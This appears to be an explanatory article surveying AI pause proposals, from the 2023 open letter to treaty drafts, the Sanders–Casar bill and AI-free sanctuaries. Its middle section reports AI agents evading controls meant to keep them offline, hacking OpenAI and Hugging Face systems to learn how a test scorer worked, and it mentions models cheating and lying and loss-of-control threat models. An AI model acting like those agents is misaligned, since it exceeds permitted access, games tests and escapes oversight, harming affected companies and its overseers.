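# Partial and comprehensive pause proposals for advanced AI, and how they are received

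## What a pause proposal specifies, and how the debate reached 2026

An AI pause is a deliberate decision to stop or slow some part of the development or use of artificial intelligence. A court that bans chatbots from its hearings, a county that stops issuing permits for data centers (the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI) and a treaty that forbids anyone to train a stronger model would all count. Most of the debate, though, is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

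A pause proposal can be sweeping in one respect and modest in another, so a single scale from partial to comprehensive describes the proposals poorly. A *general halt* would stop all development above some level of capability or computing power, whatever its use, but it might last only a few months. A *targeted restriction* limits AI only in one place, sector, use or kind of infrastructure, and it might be permanent. *Pacing* slows the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping training.

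### Five things to settle

Any pause proposal has to specify what stops, where, for how long, what ends the pause, and who enforces it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on AI systems that might build their own successors, says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

Pause proposals differ in which stage of AI development or use they would restrict. A developer first needs chips and a data center. It then trains a model, which means repeatedly adjusting it using huge amounts of data and practice tasks, and later releases it for customers to use. A rule can apply at any of these stages. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes one plan that would cap the computing power anyone may use for training, with worldwide monitoring, and another that would halt the production of new AI chips and might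 leave existing ones unrestricted. Other limits apply only at the last stage, when customers use the model. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand people at the two rival companies urged their own employers to resist similar pressure. Their letter concerned what customers may do with the models rather than whether anyone should build them.

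It matters which stage of development a pause covers. The model behind the best-known AI accident of 2026, described below, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a ban on releases would not have covered it.

A limit on training also needs a threshold, which can be set in many ways. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several: freezing each company at its current level, letting other companies catch up with the leader but go no further, forbidding progress past some dangerous capability, or capping the chips one organization may hold. The post favors a threshold based on time. Permitted AI would have to stay far enough below the dangerous level that a skilled, well-funded team would still need some minimum period to reach that level.

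Where a pause applies matters mostly because developers elsewhere could continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a short pause inside the United States could achieve something, since most frontier development happens there, but that a longer one would need worldwide enforcement. In its essay, Anthropic likewise says that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

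A proposal can set a fixed term, after which the pause lapses unless someone renews it, or it can keep the pause in place until a condition is met. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a 2023 debate, distinguishes a simple pause from a conditional one and from a "regulatory pause", which would last until society had finished its political preparations. A *conditional pause* takes effect only when a test shows a stated level of danger and safeguards are not ready. The most developed version is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They investigate and fix the problem, then resume work when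 the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

Very few people have thought hard about how a pause should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that stated a condition under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied country may leave. Each way of ending an AI agreement has a defect. If everyone knows the expiry date, developers can spend the interval preparing to advance quickly once the limit lifts. A council of experts could decide when the danger has passed, but governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, and may refuse to sign if they expect it to overrule them. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organization, set up at the start of that period,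 would specify the conditions for relaxing the limit. Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

A pause proposal also has to specify how the pause would be enforced. Companies can restrain themselves, sign contracts with a shared auditor, or obey a statute, and states can bind one another by treaty. These options differ in legal standing as well as in strength. Felstead warns that a formal agreement among competitors to stop developing products looks like an output restriction, which US antitrust courts ordinarily condemn without hearing the justification. If each company pauses on its own, the lack of coordination means that the pause raises little legal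 concern but also achieves little. A law that required everyone to stop would largely remove the antitrust problem, but such laws are scarce. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in seven.

### Four examples

Four cases show how the dimensions combine. The first is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that made "pause" a common word in this debate. In the second, which Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to cut off foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The third is Finke's treaty, and the fourth is the "Halt" in *AI Governance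 to Avoid Extinction*.

| Example | What stops | Where | How long | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months | No condition beyond the minimum term | The labs, in a verifiable way; governments if the labs do not act quickly |
| US order of June 2026, in Perez | Access to two released models | One company, with effect worldwide | 19 days, with no published term | A new filter against the known way around the safeguards | US Commerce Department |
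| Finke, cap on training | Training runs above a set amount of computing power | NATO members and China | A fixed first period | Conditions that a new organization, set up at the start, specifies after that period | The signatories, mostly through the reputational cost of cheating |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the Halt | Advanced AI development; narrow systems for biology or medicine continue | Perhaps the US first, then the world | Open-ended | Justified confidence that development will not cause catastrophe | A global regime, still to be designed |

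The letter was partial in time, since it would have bound every laboratory but only for six months. The Commerce Department's order was partial in scope. It applied to two products of one company and left Anthropic free to keep training. Finke's cap is partial in degree because it would limit only computing power. Better data and algorithms would keep improving the models, so development would slow but not stop. Only the Halt can be called comprehensive, and even it would allow some AI work to continue.

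### Safety advocates and critics of technology

Two groups do most of the arguing for restrictions. *Safety advocates* worry mainly that advanced AI will escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Many of them work at AI companies. *Critics of technology* object to what AI does to work, nature, human dignity, or people who come to depend on it, and they would still object if AI were fully controllable. Many of them reject the label "anti-technology".

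Some objections to AI don't depend on whether models can be controlled. Suppose engineers proved that a model would always do what its owners intended. A safety advocate would lose a large part of the case for a pause, though not all of it, since owners can intend terrible things. Someone who objects to machines writing children's essays, or to a data center drawing on the local river, would still have the same reasons to object.

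The labels are rough, and many people belong to both groups. The 2023 letter mixes the two sets of worries. Its signatories asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and whether we should risk losing control of civilization. Its references include *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text for people who fear machines much smarter than humans. In March 2026 the institute that published the letter released a Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose themes are dignity, liberty, community and the replacement of human workers.

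### The 2023 letter

On March 22, 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The institute's founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, an investor and former Skype engineer, and it was already among the most vocal organizations calling for AI regulation (Fortune, 2023). In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that its request was narrow and that it did not want a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. OpenAI had written that "at some point" the most advanced efforts might need to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and the signatories replied that this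 point had come.

More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Training went on regardless. "No lab paused," Felstead writes, and his explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow. The letter had a clear answer to what should stop and for how long, and almost none to who would make it happen; its fallback was that governments should step in. (What it did to policy over the following years is a separate matter.)

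Sceptics treat the years since the letter as a refutation of it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) remarks that three years have passed, that humans are still around and that US unemployment is 4.3 percent. This is a fair point against anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but a weaker one against the letter, which gave no date for a disaster and was mostly about systems that did not yet exist.

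### The Hugging Face incident

By the time of that post, an AI developer had unexpectedly revived the idea. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company put into use. It argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the means to verify that developers were doing so. Anthropic itself did not pause. The accident happened after the paper was published.

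In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents (models set up to act on computers over many steps) got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No person had directed them to do so. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing its source. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19 and linked it to that intrusion the next day, and OpenAI went public on July 21.

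About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported from an independent investigation published on August 26. Early accounts had suggested one or two agents. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers June 26 to July 13, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter window, July 7 to 13. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They write that, except where they note it, no redaction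 removed anything important to their conclusions.

Perez quotes the investigators' finding that the agents' attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. So the incident is good evidence that capable agents will break rules nobody thought they could break to pass a test, and that a leading company can take days to notice, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI would try to seize power. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training. Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models, and the two announcements came roughly a week apart.

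By July 30, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that company co-founders and chief scientists now supported a cause previously associated with AI skeptics, academics and local opponents of data centers. Even so, on August 28, two days after publishing its report on the incident, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

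### Jacob Coxon's resignation

That detail comes from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, an article mainly about Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon announced his departure on X on Tuesday, September 8. Nolan gives the day as Monday, but Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, and other reporters say Tuesday. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed that nobody else would behave well and that they therefore had to get there first. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

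The post had over 115 million views by the next day. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. He had been there four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to read the warning as an attempt to raise the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Such figures are personal judgments that nobody can check, but they do show that people inside the company believe what Coxon said they believe.

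Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible, but he did not think these would be enough to prevent a global race. He said that "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" might be enough, as quoted in CTech's *"Gambling with our lives": Anthropic researcher quits over race to superintelligence*. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the same day, "We can't pause," because China would not. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favor of pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours.

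## The case for a general halt

People who want a general halt think that pacing would delay a disaster without preventing it. By December 2026 Amodei had proposed legislation to slow frontier development, and AI safety experts objected that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who has a rival bill, comparing the AI companies to a driver racing towards a cliff, who needs to brake, not just ease off the gas.

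Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, have written the fullest argument for stopping. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In outline, their reasoning is:

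1. Nobody can yet show that superintelligence would stay under human control.
2. If people lost control, they might never regain it.
3. The danger begins when a developer trains such a system and runs it internally, before any release.
4. A developer in any country could create the danger for everyone.

They conclude that only a stop to development, in every country capable of it, would remove the danger.

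### Unproven control and irreversible harm

A modern model's behavior comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals off those numbers or write a chosen goal into them. As evidence that control is hard, Scher and colleagues cite developers' failures at much easier tasks. Users still find prompts that make models produce what developers forbid. Models also cheat on tasks by taking unintended shortcuts, and they lie to users, although developers have tried to stop both.

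This is good evidence that nobody has solved the control problem. It doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the same institute, made the much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues cite the book, but ask what governments should do if the chance of extinction were only about 10 percent.

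Scher and colleagues take their risk estimate from surveys and public statements. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would accept such odds, since nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

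A lower estimate of the risk would not by itself defeat the argument for a halt, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to eight million expected deaths. A sceptic who accepts those odds needs another reason to reject a halt, such as a belief that it would not work or that the medicines it delayed would have saved a comparable number of lives.

Loss of control differs from AI's other dangers because it is irreversible. Scher and colleagues expect that humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, new weapons or AI-assisted surveillance, terrible as these might be. But an AI system capable of permanently disempowering people might kill everyone, either deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that took no account of human survival.

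People usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators study what happened and engineers change the next plane. But proponents of a general halt expect the hardest control problems to appear only in AI systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, so success with weaker models would give limited reassurance. They also doubt that developers could continue for now and stop just before the dangerous point, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear.

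An optimist can answer that failures so far have been small and recoverable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people found out, and OpenAI changed its practices. If more capable systems also fail in minor ways first, developers will have many chances to learn. Advocates of a halt can point out that OpenAI took days to notice, even though those agents were trying to pass a test and apparently weren't trying to evade people for good. Neither side can settle this with existing models, because they disagree about whether failures will still give warning once models are much more capable than the people watching them.

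Scher and colleagues also consider whether society could adapt and build defenses, as it does with most dangerous technology. They think this would probably fail for at least one new technology. Biological weapons, for example, may be cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have the advantage for a while. AI may become able to break into critical computer systems before anyone has used AI to secure them.

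### Why a ban on releasing models would be too narrow

A ban on release would not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Scher and colleagues argue for acting before training because, once a model that could cause a catastrophe exists, regulators must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which would take more invasive measures.

The same applies to a model that can automate AI research. Its owner could use it in private to find better training methods, which would make up for any limit on chips. The plan, published in November 2025, would halt progress before such systems exist. By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote most of the company's code, so the margin the plan relied on has already shrunk.

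They don't think one country could stop the danger alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. They also think delay would make a later agreement harder to verify, because chips spread to more places and governments that come to see superintelligence as a military asset may build secret facilities.

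### Four proposals

Campaigners and researchers have been drafting proposals for a worldwide halt since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Four later proposals vary considerably in how detailed they are.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or could be expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images, could continue. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an agency modeled on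 the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval to deploy models and to train any above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggests one billion parameters. GPT-2, released in 2019, was already larger, so the agency would review models far below the frontier.

PauseAI also wants individual countries, especially the United States, to act immediately, though it doubts that any country would pause for long alone. Its proposal dates from October 2024. Leading companies now sell models far stronger than GPT-4, so the same rule would stop them from training replacements for their existing products.

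The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much shorter. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed it. Scher and colleagues report that it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and controllably. It sets no computing threshold and names no enforcer. People who would disagree about the details of a treaty can sign such a text, but it gives regulators no way to recognize superintelligence before someone builds it.

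Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show what such a prohibition could look like. It also designs the worldwide regime, a task that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the same institute, had left to others. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could train freely below 10²². People could keep using the models they already have.

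To verify that nobody was cheating, the coalition would control the chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized ones:

1. Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing AI chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections.
2. The coalition would track new chips from the small number of companies that make them, so that nobody could smuggle them away.
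3. Owners would move their chips into monitored facilities. Outside these, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors with physical access would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips might later do some of this work.

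If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the outright ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach the approval rule's threshold of 10²². The 16-chip limit therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the approval rule.

Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today, and in five years it would achieve what now takes 243 times as many operations. Single discoveries can also bring sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations required about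 sevenfold.

The agreement would also ban research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. The authors concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

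If a country openly refused to comply, the coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. It could then escalate to other means of disrupting that country's AI work, which might include sabotage or military force.

Such a regime would give governments considerable power over researchers and computing. Scher and colleagues accept that some governments could abuse it, but they think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. This reply applies only if someone solves the control problem, which they consider unlikely to happen in time. Otherwise, the risk of extinction is the only remaining argument for surveillance.

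### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, is the only one of the four proposals that is a national bill. Accounts of it differ, partly because its sponsors announced it on September 3, 2026, almost three weeks before they released the text. The full text was unavailable that day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and a widely read post on X claimed that the bill would pause all AI development in the United States.

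The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, proposed to pause only "advanced AI development" but did not define "advanced". The bill's later section-by-section summary defined advanced AI as systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations, as Stan reports. When the sponsors presented the text on September 23, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

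The description of superintelligence also changed. The early summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. In the later text, by Stan's account, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks to qualify. The bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performs elsewhere. The best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, so the early wording could easily have covered them.

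Under the early summary, anyone who violated or circumvented the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes 20 years as the maximum in some cases, so the claim on X that violators "will face" 20 years overstates the penalty.

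It is harder to resolve whether the bill would ban systems with certain traits or only subject them to closer supervision. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the abilities to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new regulator to watch for. An outright ban on such systems could reach well beyond superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this complaint, arguing that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The complaint is much weaker if the traits only prompt closer supervision.

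The bill's sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. In a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause work if a model became too capable for its safeguards. Cappelletti names a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters.

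The table gives the bill two rows because its permanent ban and its temporary pause work differently.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Threshold | Duration | What would end it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | 10¹² parameters, 10²⁵ operations, or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's | Open-ended, possibly forever | A guarantee of safety and strong democratic control | UN treaty, international agency, chip tracking and inspections |
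| Statement on Superintelligence, in Scher and colleagues | Development of superintelligence | None | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | None specified |
| Draft agreement, Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | Potentially decades | Suggested conditions, including a years-long record of solving control problems | Coalition led by the US and China, with chip inspections, sanctions and stronger measures |
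| Sanders–Casar pause, in Stan | Work on advanced AI in the United States | 10²⁵ operations | Temporary, with no fixed term | A fully staffed Department of Artificial Intelligence with clear rules | Federal penalties, up to 20 years in prison |
| Sanders–Casar ban, in Stan | Building or deploying superintelligence in the United States | Better than humans in most domains or tasks, or able to destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent | Only a new law | Federal penalties, up to 20 years in prison |

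Some models stronger than the original GPT-4 took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A developer could train either one without crossing the bill's threshold for advanced AI, but the draft agreement would forbid both. Both also fall below PauseAI's threshold for operations, but its test of expected capabilities would cover them.

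### Marcus's objection to a permanent, unilateral ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it because he thinks a permanent ban that binds only the United States goes too far. But he accepts much of the case for stopping. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he says the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He also wants a federal AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023, and he did not object to Sanders's own post on X calling for an immediate global pause.

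The sponsors can reply to the objection about permanence that only the bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent. The pause on advanced AI is temporary and fairly close to what Marcus would accept. The ban covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, which few people would want to legalize later. But it also covers any system that beats humans in most domains, whether or not people can control it. If researchers solved the control problem in 2040, building a safe superintelligence would still be a crime until Congress changed the law.

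The other three proposals avoid this problem by making their prohibitions conditional. Even Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer whom Cappelletti quotes in support of the bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". PauseAI allows for a permanent prohibition, but only if the control problem proves unsolvable. Marcus's point about permanence is therefore a good reason to add an exit condition to the bill, but it does little to justify rejecting a halt.

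His point about unilateral action is harder to answer, because the halt's most careful advocates agree with it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain six months, so it could not hold back superintelligence for decades. *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, similarly argues that a US ban would help China without removing the risks.

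The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the early summary also mentions export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement, Roll Call reports. He also said that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a reasonable answer to a company that would prefer to regulate itself, but it does not address what the United States should do if it stops and other countries continue. The bill sets no deadline for other countries to join an agreement, and nothing in the sponsors' summary would lift the pause if they refused.

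### What would end a halt

Opponents also complain that nobody has said what would happen after a halt. People already use AI widely and have invested enormous sums in it, so opponents see stopping without a plan as reckless. A movement that offers only to avoid harm may also struggle to win supporters.

Some advocates reply that the question can wait, just as people whose house is on fire put the fire out before they discuss whether to go on living there. They think the public should decide what comes next, after it has had time to learn about the technology. They also think a pause would give governments a chance to set the pace of development instead of leaving it to competition.

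This is a fair answer to anyone who would refuse to begin a halt until every later question had an answer. But unlike a fire, which usually stays out once extinguished, a halt needs continual enforcement, which gets harder as algorithms improve. Chips and ideas that accumulate during the halt could also cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Before agreeing to a halt, governments would want to know how long they might have to enforce it, so the exit condition affects who will join.

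The four proposals offer conditions of very different quality for ending the halt. PauseAI's is the strictest. Read literally, its requirement of guaranteed safety would make the halt permanent, because no engineer can guarantee the safety of an airliner, let alone a superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus, which is easier to imagine, but it does not specify which scientists count or how much dissent would prevent consensus.

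The bill's pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, even if researchers had learned nothing more about how to control AI. Conversely, a Congress or president who disliked the department could leave posts empty, which would prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

Scher and colleagues come closest to proposing a test of the danger itself. Their suggested conditions are a strong research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

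The proposal's own argument raises a difficulty for this list. If the hardest control problems appear only in highly capable systems, researchers confined to weaker ones could build a long record of success and still not know whether their methods would work on the stronger ones. The monitored project is presumably meant to address this by advancing slowly, but someone would have to rely on incomplete evidence when approving its first step beyond the old limit. A halt could make that decision better informed and less hurried, but it could not remove the risk entirely.

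How long the halt should last depends partly on whether AI can help with alignment research. Some companies hope AI systems will do much of this work, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, more capable ones would be riskier to build, and it might be impossible to trust either. They accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially. But mainly because nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve, they propose an agreement that could last for decades, though leaders could end it sooner.

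Governments might also end the agreement for a worse reason, which is that they suspect a rival of secretly building superintelligence. Waiting for the exit conditions could then seem more dangerous than abandoning the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders in this position may have to weigh the risk of the secret project against the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

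## The case for AI-free spaces and sector bans

A general halt would do little for someone who objects to AI that already exists. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using the models they have, so a school could still mark essays with AI and a lonely teenager could still confide in a chatbot. People who object to these uses want limits that keep AI out of particular places and activities, whether or not anyone is training a stronger model.

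Antonio Pele, a legal scholar, proposed "AI-free sanctuaries" in a 2023 article for The Conversation, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. He took the idea of sanctuary from Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of "surveillance capitalism", who had written about the churches and monasteries where oppressed communities once found refuge. Pele feared that people who get instant answers from a machine would lose the ability to think and make moral judgments for themselves. His manifesto has four provisional articles:

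1. People could opt out of AI support in sensitive areas of their choice, for as long as they liked.
2. Opting out would never cost them anything, economically or socially.
3. Everyone would have the right to a final decision by a human being.
4. Public authorities, working with civil society and private companies, would decide which areas are especially sensitive (education and health, for instance) and which groups, such as children, need protection from intrusive AI.

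Pele's position is less moderate than it first appears. He writes that sanctuaries mean stronger regulation, not prohibition, but the same article calls for prohibiting AI-powered search engines and software that analyzes candidates' faces in job interviews. He wanted to ban the search engines because the technology was not ready. That argument weakens as the technology improves, and AI answers are now an ordinary part of searching the web. The better arguments for AI-free spaces don't depend on AI making mistakes.

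### Goods that need a person

Some goods seem to depend on who provides them. A jury is made up of people who live under the same laws as the defendant and could one day stand trial themselves. If a program that judged guilt more accurately than any jury took over their role, defendants might get more reliable verdicts, but they would no longer be judged by their peers.

The argument is weaker for therapy. If a patient wants to sleep better and a program's exercises work, it's hard to say what is missing. But many patients also want another person to know what they have been through and to care about it, and a program can at best imitate that. For children, the argument is mostly about development. An AI companion that never gets bored or offended could be safe and still give a child little practice at getting along with people. So the case for excluding AI is stronger the more people value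 human participation itself, rather than mainly the result.

One objection is that adults can decide this for themselves. Anyone who wants a human therapist can look for one, and anyone who prefers a chatbot harms nobody else. Pele's first article takes this approach, giving people a right to opt out without restricting anyone else. His second article shows why that may not be enough. A student who writes essays unaided while classmates use AI may get lower marks, and a right to opt out doesn't prevent this. A rule for the whole class removes the disadvantage, at least inside the classroom.

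Bans are harder to defend to people who have no human alternative. Someone facing a six-month wait for a therapist is choosing between a chatbot and nothing, and a ban takes away the chatbot without shortening the wait. Defenders of a ban can argue that cheap software would weaken the pressure to train and pay more therapists. That may be true, but people who are unwell now would go without help for the sake of a benefit that might come later.

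### Keeping skills alive

AI-free spaces could also preserve human skills. In the Prospect column *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), an internet scholar recounts warning students that ChatGPT could not be trusted for accuracy. The scholar then tried NotebookLM, a Google system that answers from documents the user supplies. It footnoted its answers, indicated when the documents didn't contain one, and wrote summaries that would have earned a graduate student reasonably high grades. That removed much of the worry about accuracy, but the scholar still feared that students would never learn to read and synthesize for themselves, and that scholars who could already do so would lose the ability.

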